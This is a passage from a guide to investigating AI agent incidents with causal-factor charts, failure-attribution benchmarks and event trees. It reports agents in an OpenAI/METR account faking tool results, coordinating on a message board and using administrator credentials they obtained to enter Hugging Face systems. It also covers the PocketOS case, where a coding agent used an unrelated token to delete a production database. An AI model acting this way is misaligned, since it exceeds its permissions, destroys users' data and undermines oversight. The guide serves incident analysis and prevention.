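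At least 96 transcripts also contained deliberately faked tool results. The known fakes were all small, obvious tests, but subtler ones might have escaped notice. METR's copy of the board dated from 20 July, by which time agents had gained enough access to alter it, though METR found no sign that they had.

### Where the two reports differ

OpenAI and METR published on the same day, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand. Their times for two main stages of the attack on 11 July are within ten minutes of each other. METR took some technical details from the companies' own timelines, which weakens the agreement as confirmation.

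OpenAI dates the first entry on the message board to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, and METR dates the first message to about 23:00. METR also reports that the agent behind that message had discovered seven hours earlier that it could create folders there, and had made some as tests. OpenAI probably counted the first test folder, while METR counted the first folder whose name was meant for other agents to read, in which case both times are right.

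The reports also differ on how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent found on the morning of 10 July. OpenAI gives 14 and METR gives 2, though the times they record for the discovery are nearly identical. Neither explains the difference. OpenAI's figure is probably more reliable, because METR added its account of the episode after leaving OpenAI's offices, when it could no longer check the transcripts. METR also did not know whether the agents had used the administrator credentials they obtained on 13 July. OpenAI's report lists the first use half an hour after the agents obtained them.

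OpenAI's table of key events is a single list, and every entry before 5 July is an action by an agent. The table omits an alert that the report describes elsewhere. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected unusual network activity, and OpenAI's staff traced it to the same kind of test and to agents using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On a chart with a row for OpenAI's staff, that advice would appear two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

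## Drawing the events-and-causal-factors chart

An events-and-causal-factors chart is a timeline of a run's events that also shows the conditions that affected each event, with arrows to show the connections. Most of the charting rules come from the 1978 manual by Buys and Clark and the Savannah River handbook that reprints it. Both tell investigators to depart from the rules where that makes the chart clearer.

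### Symbols and wording

The manual teaches the rules with an invented accident. A construction company parks a dump truck on a hill and shuts down for the weekend. On Saturday a nine-year-old boy finds the cab unlocked, climbs in and plays with the controls. The truck rolls down the hill and hits a parked car, and the boy breaks a leg.

Events go in rectangles, in order from left to right, each with its date. The primary events, which lead directly to the loss or follow directly from it, form a straight line joined by bold arrows. Here they start with the boy climbing the hill and end with his injuries. Secondary events, such as the driver parking the truck on Friday, affected the primary ones less directly, so they go on separate lines above or below.

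Conditions go in ovals, with dashed arrows to whatever they affected. The truck was unlocked and its wheels had no chocks, and both conditions had been true since the driver parked it.

A dashed outline marks a presumptive item. The boy probably released the brake, but the investigators had no firm evidence, so that event has a dashed outline. The condition that nobody had told the drivers about the company's rule on locking vehicles also has one. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a dashed outline is no excuse for a less thorough investigation, and that investigators should keep looking for evidence that would justify a solid outline.

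DOE's 2024 standard has a few more symbols. This table applies the full set to the lunch invitation.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Event | Agent called the email tool |
| Dashed rectangle | Presumptive event | Harness sent the call to the mail server |
| Oval | Condition | Agent's account had permission to write to company-wide lists |
| Dashed oval | Presumptive condition | Manager took the address to be right |
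| Diamond | The occurrence under investigation, here the loss event | Mail server delivered the invitation to 410 people |
| Octagon | Causal factor | Approval prompt left out the address |
| Triangle | Link to the rest of a line that doesn't fit on the page | |

Octagons come last, after the investigator has tested which items were causes.

The wording of events matters more than the shapes on the chart. Buys and Clark want each event written as a short sentence with one subject and one active verb, describing a single occurrence. "Pipe wall ruptured" is an event, while "the pipe wall had a crack in it" is a condition. Events should also be precise and include a quantity where possible, so "plane descended 350 feet" is better than "plane lost altitude". Precision is often easy with an agent, because the log may contain the exact command and the number of files or rows it affected. "Agent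 cleaned up the customer table" might become "agent deleted 1,204 rows from the customer table".

*Causal Factor Charting*, a checklist from the consultancy ABS Group, lists words that suggest a box contains more than one idea, including "and", "because", "then" and "as a result of". Under the checklist, every item on the chart also needs a source, such as a witness's initials, or "LC" for a logical conclusion. For an agent's run, the source should normally be a log file and a step number.

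Finally, each event should follow directly from the events and conditions before it. A mechanic adjusts the wheels because he found them out of line, and he found that because he checked them. If an event doesn't follow, the investigator has probably left out a step.

### Working back from the loss

The investigator usually starts with the loss event, then steps back slightly in time and adds the most immediate causes. The investigator asks whether those causes would have been sufficient to produce the event. If not, something is missing. The same process is then repeated for each new item.

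Working backward from the outcome saves a lot of work with agents. A run may contain hundreds of steps, and somebody reading from the beginning can't know which of them matter. Suppose we start from the 410 delivered invitations. Their delivery by the mail server required a message addressed to design-all. That message required the manager's approval and the agent's choice of address, and the choice of address depended on the directory search. None of these steps depended on the agent's reading of the calendar, so it can stay off the chart.

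However, working back from the loss only finds events that the investigator already knows how to connect to it. Reading the log forward once afterwards helps to find refused calls, error messages, changes of plan and compactions that are not yet on the chart.

The chart may also need to continue past the loss. DOE recommends extending it to the moment of discovery if people noticed the damage late, and through the response if the response went badly. An agent may keep working after the loss and even report success, so the investigator should look at the rest of the run before deciding where to end the chart.

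Investigators also have to decide where the chart begins. Armstrong and colleagues leave the scope to the investigators' judgement in each case. For an agent, I suggest going back at least to the decisions that gave it its tools, credentials and instructions, which usually means looking beyond the run's own log.

Investigators rarely learn facts in the order they happened, so Buys and Clark recommend starting the chart on the first day and writing each item on an index card that can be moved around a wall. A spreadsheet or drawing program works just as well if its items are easy to move.

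### What ECFA+ adds

A Dutch group, the Noordwijk Risk Initiative Foundation, later revised the method. In *ECFA+ Events and Conditional Factors Analysis Manual*, Kingston, Jager and colleagues (2007) set out to collect a decade of refinements to Buys and Clark's version, and they replaced "causal factors" with "conditional factors" in the name. The new name is a useful reminder that putting something on a chart doesn't establish that it was a cause.

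The revised method also gives uncertainty more prominence. *The Contribution of ECFA+ to Investigating and Learning from Incidents* (Frei, Kingston and colleagues, 2004) describes it as a way for investigators to organise both what they know and what they are uncertain about. A dashed outline only marks a box as uncertain. A question written beside the box, such as "Which file contained the token?", also shows a colleague what evidence is missing and where to look next.

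Four of the five ECFA+ authors also wrote *3CA Form C* (Kingston, Koornneef and colleagues, 2010), a guide to analysing the most important events once they are in sequence. It tells investigators to describe each event as an actor and an action, in a simple positive statement, and especially to avoid "did not" and "failed to". Kingston and colleagues argue that these phrases put too much emphasis on individual responsibility and discourage investigators from asking why people acted as they did.

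### From log entries to boxes

A step in an agent log is too large to be one event because it involves at least two actors, the agent that requests the operation and the tool that carries it out. A consequential step should therefore normally have two rectangles, such as "agent called the email tool" and "mail server delivered the invitation". Anything that could have stopped the damage, such as an approval prompt or a permission check, belongs between them. A harmless step, such as reading a file, needs only one rectangle.

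Once an action's result is in the agent's history, it becomes a condition on later decisions. In the lunch example, the directory search is an event, and the two similar names in the agent's history are a condition. The agent's reasoning needs its own rectangle only if its wording matters to the investigation. Any motive inferred from that reasoning goes in a dashed oval.

Prompts, permissions and stale files are conditions because they were already in place when the agent acted. Each began with an event, such as an administrator granting the permission, and that event may belong on a secondary line.

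Suppose an agent follows outdated instructions and restarts the wrong server. "Agent read the instructions" and "agent restarted server 4" are both events. The condition is that the instructions still named server 4 after an engineer had moved the service to server 7 in January. The engineer moving the service is a secondary event. If the investigator charted only the agent's actions, the restart would look like an unexplained mistake, and nobody would have a reason to correct the instructions.

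#### Actions not taken

People investigating agents often want to chart something the agent didn't do, such as asking for permission. Following Kingston and colleagues, they should fill the rectangle with what the agent did instead. "Agent failed to ask before deleting the folder" becomes "agent called the delete tool". If the agent's instructions required it to ask, that requirement goes in an oval with an arrow to the call. The reader can then see that the agent departed from its instructions, and the investigator can ask whether those instructions were still in the agent's history.

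In an example from NERC, a fault occurred on a 230-kilovolt power line where technicians had left a test switch open. The open switch disabled the protection at one end of the line and prevented a breaker from operating. "Left open" combines something the technicians did with something they didn't do. A chart can separate it into an event, "technician opened the test switch", and a condition, "test switch was open when the fault occurred". The investigator can then ask what the technicians did next, and why it made sense to them at the time.

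A condition can reasonably be negative, since a truck can be unlocked. But countless things are absent from any accident, so each absence on the chart needs a reason to be there. Kingston and colleagues require a standard, procedure or documented good practice to support every claim about what should have happened. "No confirmation step" belongs on a chart if the company's policy or ordinary practice called for one.

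They also suggest that when the actor is a machine, the analyst consider the reasoning of whoever designed or controls it. If a server accepts a destructive command, this means asking why its designers thought that was acceptable. This advice only partly fits an agent. We can ask why its developer gave it a certain tool, but we also need to know what the agent had read before it used that tool.

#### Routine steps

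A chart with a rectangle for every step would be no easier to read than the log. A run of steps can share one rectangle if the agent was doing the same kind of thing in each, changed nothing outside its own history, and produced no single result that a later event depends on. The rectangle should include the count and the step range, for example "agent read 64 files, steps 12 to 75", so that readers can check whether those steps were routine.

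Armstrong and colleagues include a real chart that does something similar. It covers a 1987 incident at Savannah River, in which staff ran a plutonium process while the impellers in one tank were not turning. The chart uses one rectangle for an evening operator's seven attempts to start the process. A separate rectangle shows a supervisor on the next shift entering a false signal that the impellers were running, which allowed the start-up to finish.

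An investigator may not know at first which steps were routine. A file search may seem unimportant until the investigator learns that one of the files contained a password. The investigator then needs to take the search out of the group of routine steps and give it its own rectangle. For the final report, Buys and Clark recommend condensing the working chart into a summary of one or two pages.

### The PocketOS deletion

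PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which those businesses relied on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted the database.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published an account the next day. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* summarises it and advises some caution, because part of the story comes from the chatbot's own report. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) retells it at more length, and the aggregator bubbles.town also summarises it. All three rely on Crane, so their agreement on a point does not independently confirm it.

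According to bubbles.town, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of a system that developers use for testing. It came across a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage similar to a disk. It then searched for a token, a string of characters that gives a program access to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

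PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses. Railway also accepted it for deleting production volumes, which The Verge says PocketOS hadn't realised. The agent called the volumeDelete operation once, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too. The deletion took nine seconds, according to gu-log.

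We start the chart with the loss event, which needs two rectangles because the agent sent a request and Railway carried it out. "The database was wiped" has no actor, and "the agent wiped the database" merges the two. For the request to cause the loss, Railway also had to accept the token and act without a confirmation, so we chart these as conditions on the deletion. The location of the backups is also a condition, since it made the loss worse.

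Working back, the agent couldn't have made the call without the token, so it must have read the file. The token's history belongs on a secondary line. The full chart, as a table, looks like this:

| Line | When | Event | Conditions that bore on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary | Before 24 April | PocketOS employee created the token (presumptive actor) | PocketOS needed to add and remove web addresses |
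| Secondary | Before 24 April | PocketOS employee saved the token in a file (presumptive) | |
| Primary | 24 April | PocketOS employee gave the agent a task (presumptive) | Task concerned the staging environment |
| Primary | 24 April | A service rejected the agent's credential (presumptive) | Credentials did not match |
| Primary | 24 April | Agent chose to delete a volume (presumptive) | Agent took the volume to be part of staging (presumptive) |
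| Primary | 24 April | Agent read a file containing the token | File was unrelated to the task; agent had access to it |
| Primary | 24 April, afternoon | Agent called volumeDelete | History contained the token |
| Primary | 24 April, afternoon | Railway deleted the production volume (loss event) | Token was valid for deleting production volumes; PocketOS had not realised this; operation had no confirmation step; volume contained its own backups |
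| Primary | After the loss | Crane asked the agent why it had acted | |
| Primary | After the loss | Agent wrote a confession | Crane's question was in its history |
| Primary | 25 April | Crane published his account | |
| Primary | Later | Unknown actor restored the data (presumptive) | A usable copy still existed (presumptive) |

The part of the chart around the loss event looks like this in the usual layout. Square brackets stand for rectangles, round brackets for ovals and angle brackets for the diamond. A question mark replaces the dashed outline.

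```
(? agent took the     (token was valid     (no confirmation     (volume contained
 volume to be part     for deleting         step)                its own backups)
 of staging)           volumes)                  ┊                      ┊
       ┊                    ┊                    ┊                      ┊
       ┊                    └┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┼┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┘
       ▼                                         ▼
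[agent called volumeDelete] ─────────► <Railway deleted the volume>
```

The chart resembles the one for the dump truck. Someone at PocketOS left a token where the agent could find it, much as the driver left the truck unlocked. In both cases, the people responsible could have acted before the last few events began.

### Gaps and conflicts in the accounts

Several items in the PocketOS table are presumptive, for different reasons. The rejected credential is inferred. In the accounts, the agent hit or found a mismatch, but a mismatch is a condition, and some event must have revealed it. An error message in the run's log would probably confirm what that event was, and the item could then be drawn with a solid outline.

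It is less certain where the agent's decision to delete a volume belongs in the sequence. In the bubbles.town account, the agent decided first and then looked for a token. It could instead have been looking for any working credential and thought of deleting the volume only after finding one that allowed it. The order matters because removing the token might have prevented both the idea and the call if the token came first, whereas an agent that had already decided might have tried another route. The order of the log entries and any reasoning saved with them could help show which came first.

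The belief that the volume was part of staging has even less support. It would explain why an agent working in staging deleted production data, but the agent may instead have known what the volume contained or never considered the question. The agent's confession can't confirm the belief, so its oval stays dashed. Clearer names could help if the agent confused the two environments, but not if it knew what the volume contained.

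It is also uncertain which interface the agent used. The Verge says the token gave access through Railway's interface for AI agents, while bubbles.town names only the volumeDelete operation and says PocketOS had made the token for Railway's command-line tool. Railway could have fixed the problem in the agent interface if only that interface lacked a confirmation step, but it would have needed a broader change if every program could delete a volume this way. For now, the chart should name the operation and note the interface as an open question.

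The accounts conflict most about the backups. gu-log says the call destroyed every volume-level backup, whereas The Verge mentions only the recent backups and adds that the data "was eventually recovered". bubbles.town mentions a backup that PocketOS kept outside the volume. So the agent may well have destroyed every backup in the volume, but it would be wrong to write that it destroyed all the backups.

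"Eventually recovered" can't go on the chart as it stands because it doesn't specify who recovered the data, when, or from what source. Railway may still have had a copy after the deletion, in which case the main loss would be the time that PocketOS and its customers spent without their records. Or PocketOS may have used the backup it kept elsewhere, in which case anything newer than that backup might still be missing. Each possibility can have its own dashed oval until records from PocketOS or Railway rule one out. Until then, the loss event should read "Railway deleted the volume", not "Railway permanently destroyed the data".

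A smaller problem is that "routine" is a judgement about the task, and we can't tell from it what Crane or a colleague asked the agent to do. An investigator would need the exact prompt before relying on this part of the chart, because an instruction to "fix the staging credentials by any means" would be a very different condition from an instruction to run some tests.

### Common mistakes

Most charting errors are visible on the page, even to somebody who knows little about the incident. These examples use the PocketOS case.

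| Mistake | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Merging events | The box contains "and" or "then", as in "agent found a token and deleted the volume" | Draw one rectangle for each action |
| Leaving out the actor | The verb is passive, as in "the data was recovered" | Name the actor, or write "unknown actor" in a dashed rectangle |
| Charting a verdict | The box contains a word such as "reckless" or "rogue" | Give the command that the agent sent |
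| Skipping a step | An event doesn't follow from the one before, as when a credential mismatch leads straight to a deletion | Look for the missing step, here the reading of the file |
| Starting at the first line of the log | The agent is the only actor before the loss, and there is no secondary line | Find out who set up its credentials, tools and instructions |
| Treating an inference as a fact | A belief or motive has a solid outline, but its only source is the agent's later explanation | Use a dashed outline and write down what evidence would settle it |
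| Adding conditions for completeness | An oval has no arrow to any event | Identify the event it affected, or remove it |

An important event with no conditions is also suspicious. Buys and Clark treat it as a sign that the investigator needs more facts. If "agent called volumeDelete" had no ovals attached, the chart would imply that the agent made the call for no reason and that nothing about its situation contributed.

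The hardest mistake to notice is settling on a story too early. Buys and Clark let investigators sketch roughly how an accident could have happened, but warn them not to commit to that sketch. The risk is greater when an agent has already written a fluent confession, because a chart built from the confession will be tidy and complete. One warning sign is that the chart barely changes as new records arrive. Armstrong and colleagues suggest showing the chart to the people involved and asking whether it is correct. At PocketOS, those people would include whoever created the token, who may remember what they thought it could do.

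## Deciding which events and conditions were causes

Once the chart is finished, the investigator has to decide which of its events and conditions were causal factors. For the necessity test, the investigator considers each item separately and asks whether the loss would have happened without it. The sufficiency test is to ask whether all the causal factors together were enough to produce the loss.

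### Testing a refund

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer bought eight lamps at $80 each, $640 in total, and sent one back, so the shop owes $80.

1. The agent reads the order, which lists eight lamps.
2. The agent reads the warehouse's return record, which gives the order number and, further down, "units received: 1".
3. The agent writes a case note: "Order returned. Refund due: $640."
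4. The agent reads the refund policy, which says that refunds go to the original card.
5. The agent calls the payment tool with the amount $640, and the payment service pays the customer.

The shop has lost $560. The necessity test gives these results:

| Item | What would have happened without it | Causal factor? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote $640 in the case note | Agent would probably have requested $80 | Probably |
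| Agent read the refund policy | Customer would still have received $640 | No |
| Agent called the payment tool with $640 | Customer would not have received $640 | Yes |
| Return record listed the count far below the order number | Agent might have noticed the count | Uncertain |
| Shop required approval only for refunds over $1,000 | A person would have seen the request and might have refused it | Possibly |

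The answers depend on what replaces the item. For the $640 the agent wrote at step 3, the natural replacement is the correct amount. For the approval limit, the replacement might be a rule requiring a person to approve every refund, but that person could have approved this one too. As with the lunch invitation, answers about the agent's own choices are only probable.

The necessity test also counts too many things as causes. The loss would not have happened if the customer had never bought any lamps, but nobody would call the sale a cause. Investigators normally keep only the items that departed from a standard or that somebody could reasonably change.

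Sometimes the test wrongly excludes an item. Suppose the agent had saved the figure of $640 in a summary as well as in the note, and would have used whichever record it found. Removing either one alone would change nothing, so both would fail the test. If two items could each have produced the loss, the investigator should ask what would have happened without either.

The sufficiency test is good at finding missing items. Suppose the investigator's list contains only the case note, the payment call and the approval limit. The finance team points out that these should not be enough, because the payment service compares each refund with the warehouse's count and rejects any that is too high. The investigator then learns that an engineer had switched off this comparison during a software update, which the agent's log would not have shown.

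### The step that acts and the step that decides

The agent settled on the amount at step 3. Step 5 moved the money and passes the necessity test, but the agent only copied the amount there. The payment would have passed a check against the case note, so it would be more useful to have the agent check the case note against the return record.

Agents usually gather information, reach a conclusion and then act on it, so a harmful call often comes several steps after the decision behind it. The investigator can find that decision by tracing the harmful value back to the step where the agent first used it for that purpose, then checking whether it was right given what the agent had read. The value at step 3 was wrong because the return record listed one unit. If the record had listed eight, the agent would have passed on the warehouse's error.

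*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) automates a check of this kind. It estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then classifies the decision as using them faithfully, introducing an error, passing one on or repairing one. In the paper's example, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu are the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. An agent misread this result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error carried through to the final answer.

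In tests on four sets of failed runs, these classifications improved the method's accuracy in finding the responsible step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. Using only information about which steps relied on which others gave mixed results. Knowing how an agent used its information seems more useful than knowing where the information came from.

An error's consequences can also look worse than the error itself. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and reached an irrelevant page. Its later attempts to recover also went wrong. Someone skimming the log would probably notice the failed recoveries before the wrong click.

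### Hindsight

An investigator knows how the run ended, and this makes the ending seem more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had learned the outcome of a historical conflict rated that outcome as more likely than people who had not.

In the refund case, "units received: 1" looks like an obvious warning to anyone who knows about the missing $560, but at step 2 it may have been one field among forty. To judge how noticeable it was, the investigator could give a colleague the log up to step 3, mixed with logs of refunds that went well, and ask which look wrong.

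It also helps to check how often the suspicious behaviour was harmless. If the agent writes "Order returned" in every case note, including the correct ones, the phrase was not a sign that this run was going wrong. The investigator would learn more by looking at how the agent handles partial returns.

### The objection to event chains

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that chains of events are a poor model of accidents. An investigator can always extend a chain back, so the choice of where to stop is partly arbitrary, and investigators often stop at the operator. Using chains also encourages investigators to look for direct causes, although organisational pressures and missing feedback may matter more. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher whose work influenced Leveson's, described how people under pressure to save money and effort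 can gradually move a system toward an accident through decisions that each seem reasonable at the time.

Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst using her method identifies which limits the system should have kept to, who or what was supposed to enforce them, and what information those enforcers received about whether the system was staying within them.

The refund agent could easily have this kind of problem. Suppose the shop learns about refund errors only from complaints. Customers who receive too little complain, but those who receive too much usually don't. The managers see very few complaints, conclude that the agent is reliable and raise the approval limit from $200 to $1,000. More overpayments then go through, and the managers still don't find out about them.

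People who use causal-factor charts can reply that a chart can include all of this. "Manager raised the approval limit" is an event on a secondary line, and "shop measured refund errors by complaints" is a condition that affected it. I think this reply is right about what a chart can contain. A loop is awkward to draw because time runs only from left to right, but the investigator can draw each pass through it separately.

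Leveson's objection still applies to a chart drawn only from the agent's log, which records nothing about managers or complaints. So for each limit that failed to prevent the loss, the investigator should ask who set it and how that person would have learned it was too loose.

### Finding the decisive step by reading the log

Reading a long log is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. The usual version of the task comes from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with agreed answers). The model receives the log of a failed run and must name the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction alone would have made the run succeed. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model chooses the same step as the human annotators.

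Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents on tasks such as web research. CaptainAgent produced 126 of them, none longer than ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and are much longer, with up to 130 steps. In the original tests, step accuracy was about 14%, which is not far above guessing. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a random choice is right in about 16% of the short runs and 6% of the long ones.

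Later methods gave more help to the model that reads the log. AgentRx, from early 2026, derives rules from the log and the tools' specifications, checks which steps broke them, and gives the confirmed violations to the model. For the refund agent, one rule might be that a refund can't exceed the value of the returned goods. AgentRx's developers also released 115 annotated failures. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentRx on Who&When with three models, and AgentRx found the labelled step in 36% to 40% of runs.

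#### Reading what the agent read

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full text it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that this makes at least 21% of the cases impossible to settle reliably. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures that include the inputs. A model that could search these records found the labelled step in 30% of runs, compared with 17% when it had only the agents' outputs, which is good evidence for saving the exact context at each step. Letting the model rerun steps raised the figure to 33%.

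Early errors were often the hardest to find. In the Magentic-One runs, the model found 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run, but only 8% of those in the first third. An investigator who relies on a model's reading should therefore be especially careful with the early steps.

TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch an error and missed it, the annotators blame that agent. Suppose the shop adds a second agent to check refund amounts, and that agent approves the $640. The decisive step is still the case note under the Who&When definition, but it is the approval under TraceElephant's. Both answers are reasonable, and a chart can include both steps as causal factors.

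#### What the labels measure

The expert annotators of these benchmarks mostly had to judge from the record which step was decisive, so a score of 100% would mean perfect agreement with people who could be wrong about what would have happened if that step had gone differently. Annotators also disagree with each other. Before discussing their differences, TraceElephant's annotators scored 0.64 for agreement on the decisive step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

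Some failures have no decisive step in the run. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs and discarded 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. A model that must always choose a step would have attributed all 12 failures to the agent.

*Who&When Pro*, published in July 2026, avoids relying on annotators' judgement by creating the errors. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to some point and then injects an error. This produced 12,326 failed runs, some involving images and video, in which the location of the error is known. The main doubt is whether injected errors resemble natural ones. The steps after the injection are also random, so a few of these runs might have failed without the injected error.

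#### The methods of October 2026

Deng and colleagues first build a graph of which steps used the results of earlier ones, then trace each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. Finally, they use a model to assess whether the agent could have acted correctly at each candidate step, and whether that would have made the run succeed. This is the necessity test, based on the model's prediction instead of an actual rerun. The method found the labelled step in 52.7% of the Who&When runs.

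Other methods examine a language model's internal activity as it processes the log. Jin and colleagues train a small network to recognise decisive steps from this activity. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues look for unusual activity, and shift some of the suspicion from later steps to the earlier steps that those steps drew on. This shift raised step accuracy from 39% to 48% on the short Who&When runs, but made almost no difference on another benchmark.

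In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked current models directly what caused the failures. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on the short runs, at 52%, and Opus 4.8 scored highest on the long ones, at 39%.

Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of smaller models. For Qwen 7B, the classifier found the step annotators had labelled as the error in 48% of short runs, while the best prompt found it in 14%. They conclude that models encode the answer internally without outputting it. But only the classifier had been trained on labelled examples, so part of the gap may come from learning where annotators tend to place errors.

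#### Comparing the scores

The scores come from different runs and conditions, so they can't be put into a single ranking.

| Test | Runs scored | Best step accuracy | What limits the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, original tests | 184 | About 14% | Models and prompts from 2025 |
| Who&When, Deng and colleagues | 184 | 52.7% | One score for short and long runs together |
| Who&When, Zheng and colleagues | Apparently 63 short and 28 long | 52.4% short, 39.3% long | Few runs |
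| Who&When, Jin and colleagues | 124 short and 58 long | 45.4% short, 33.3% long | Method learned from about 1,500 other failed runs |
| Who&When, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | Half of each group | 47.6% short, 34.5% long | Researchers used other labelled runs from each group to choose settings |
| TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues | 220 | 30.3% by reading | Model knew the correct outcome and saw all inputs |
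| TraceElephant, Jin and colleagues | 175 | 35.7% CaptainAgent, 27.0% Magentic-One | Leaves out the coding agent's runs |
| TraceElephant, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | Half of each group | 42.6% CaptainAgent, 30.4% Magentic-One | Leaves out the coding agent's runs and all the inputs |
| Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues | 300 | 80.3% | Injected errors |
| Who&When Pro, Jin and colleagues | 1,251 | 91.4% | Injected errors; method learned from other Pro runs |

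The number of runs in Zheng and colleagues' test is inferred from their percentages, which are all multiples of 1/63 or 1/28. If the inference is right, the gap on the long runs between Opus 4.8 (39.3%) and Opus 5 (35.7%) is a single run.

The same method can score very differently on the same benchmark. The simplest approach is to give a model the whole log and ask which step caused the failure. On Who&When Pro, this scored 68% to 72% in Deng and colleagues' tests but 21% to 33% in Jin and colleagues'. The two groups used different models, different samples of runs and possibly different prompts, and the published scores can't show which difference mattered most.

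It is also unclear how well success on Who&When Pro carries over to real incidents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out Pro's single-agent runs because methods already find nearly all the errors in them. On natural failures, the best methods are still wrong about half the time. They may do worse on other kinds of work. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), experts annotated 1,243 failures of agents that do long web searches. According to the paper, these runs are longer and noisier than those in earlier benchmarks and lack the reliable checks that earlier methods need.

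A real investigator often knows the correct outcome, and knowing it usually helps. It raised the best reading method's score on TraceElephant from 26% to 30%. But *AgenTracer* (2025) reports mixed results on the long Who&When runs, where DeepSeek-R1 improved from 7% to 13% when it had the correct solution, while Qwen3-Coder fell from 14% to 9%.

### What failure taxonomies can show

A failure taxonomy lists the kinds of mistakes that agents make. Researchers, or a model working for them, read many failed runs and label each with one or more kinds. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the taxonomy MAST sorts the failures in more than 1,600 runs of multi-agent systems into 14 kinds. These include problems with system design and coordination between agents, as well as mistakes by individual models.

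Such counts can help a company decide what to monitor, and they give investigators names for patterns they might otherwise overlook. They are less useful for explaining a particular loss. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) does not test its method on MAST's data because the labels identify the kind of failure but not the step or the underlying reason.

Models are also not very good at assigning the labels. On Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues' method found the right step in 80% of runs but the right kind of error in only 41%, and that was the best result of the methods they compared.

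Even a perfectly accurate label doesn't establish a cause. Suppose the shop's analysts notice that the refund agent often rereads the return record in runs that fail. They compare 200 runs and find that 25% of those with rereading failed, against 10% of those without. It would be tempting to forbid rereading. These invented figures show why that might achieve nothing:

| Refund | Agent reread the record? | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
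|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated | Yes | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Complicated | No | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Simple | Yes | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Simple | No | 80 | 4 | 5% |

Complicated refunds make the agent more likely to reread the record and more likely to fail. Within each kind of refund, runs with rereading fail about as often as runs without it. The analysts could only discover this because they had successful runs to compare and knew which refunds were complicated. A taxonomy built only from failed runs can't show that a behaviour is more common in failures than in successes. If the analysts had not thought of complexity, careful labelling would not have corrected the mistake of blaming rereading. To find out whether rereading causes failures, they would have to change whether the agent rereads and see whether the failure rate changes.

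### What reading alone supports

Reading a log can establish what the agent received, wrote and did, and it can make some explanations much more likely than others. It usually can't establish what the model would have done with a different history. These sentences might appear in a report on the refund:

| Sentence | Does reading support it? |
|---|---|
| "The agent had read a record that listed one returned unit." | Yes, if the exact context at step 3 survives |
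| "The figure of $640 first appears as a refund in the case note." | Yes |
| "The payment call used the amount from the case note." | Probably, since the amounts match and no other step gives that refund |
| "The case note is the most likely decisive step." | Yes, as a judgement, with the reasons and the other candidates |
| "With a correct case note, the agent would have paid $80." | Only as a prediction, until somebody reruns the step |
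| "The agent overpaid because the count was far down the record." | No, this needs reruns with a different layout |

Naming several candidate steps is safer than naming one. In Jin and colleagues' tests on the CaptainAgent runs from TraceElephant, the method ranked the labelled step first in 36% of runs and among its top five in 78%. Half of those runs have 13 steps or fewer, so five candidates can be a large part of the log, but the shorter list is still useful to an investigator who plans to rerun steps. The list should also include the possibility that no step by the agent was decisive.

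Investigators can be more confident about the parts of the system that follow fixed rules. If the payment service's code rejects any refund above the warehouse's count, they can tell from that code and the return record that the comparison would have stopped the $640 payment, had it been switched on. Permissions also follow fixed rules. At PocketOS, a token that could only change web addresses could not have deleted the database, even if the agent had made the same call.

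## Building an event tree for an agent task

A company that wants to prevent deletions like the one at PocketOS can use an event tree to estimate how often they are likely to happen and how much each possible change would help.

Most of the work in building an event tree comes before the analyst assigns any numbers. The analyst chooses an initiating event, lists the safeguards and decisions that follow it, puts them in order, defines success and failure for each, removes impossible combinations, and names the end states.

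### Choosing the initiating event

*Event Tree Analysis (ETA)*, a short guide with railway examples, recommends starting from the first significant deviation from normal operations and stating what happened, where and when. In its example, a train passes a signal at danger.

For a coding agent, the initiating event might be "the staging server rejected the agent's credential during an assigned task". The agent has done nothing wrong at this point, but starting here is better than starting at its first mistake because credential errors are easy to count in ordinary logs and the tree then includes the runs in which the agent responded well.

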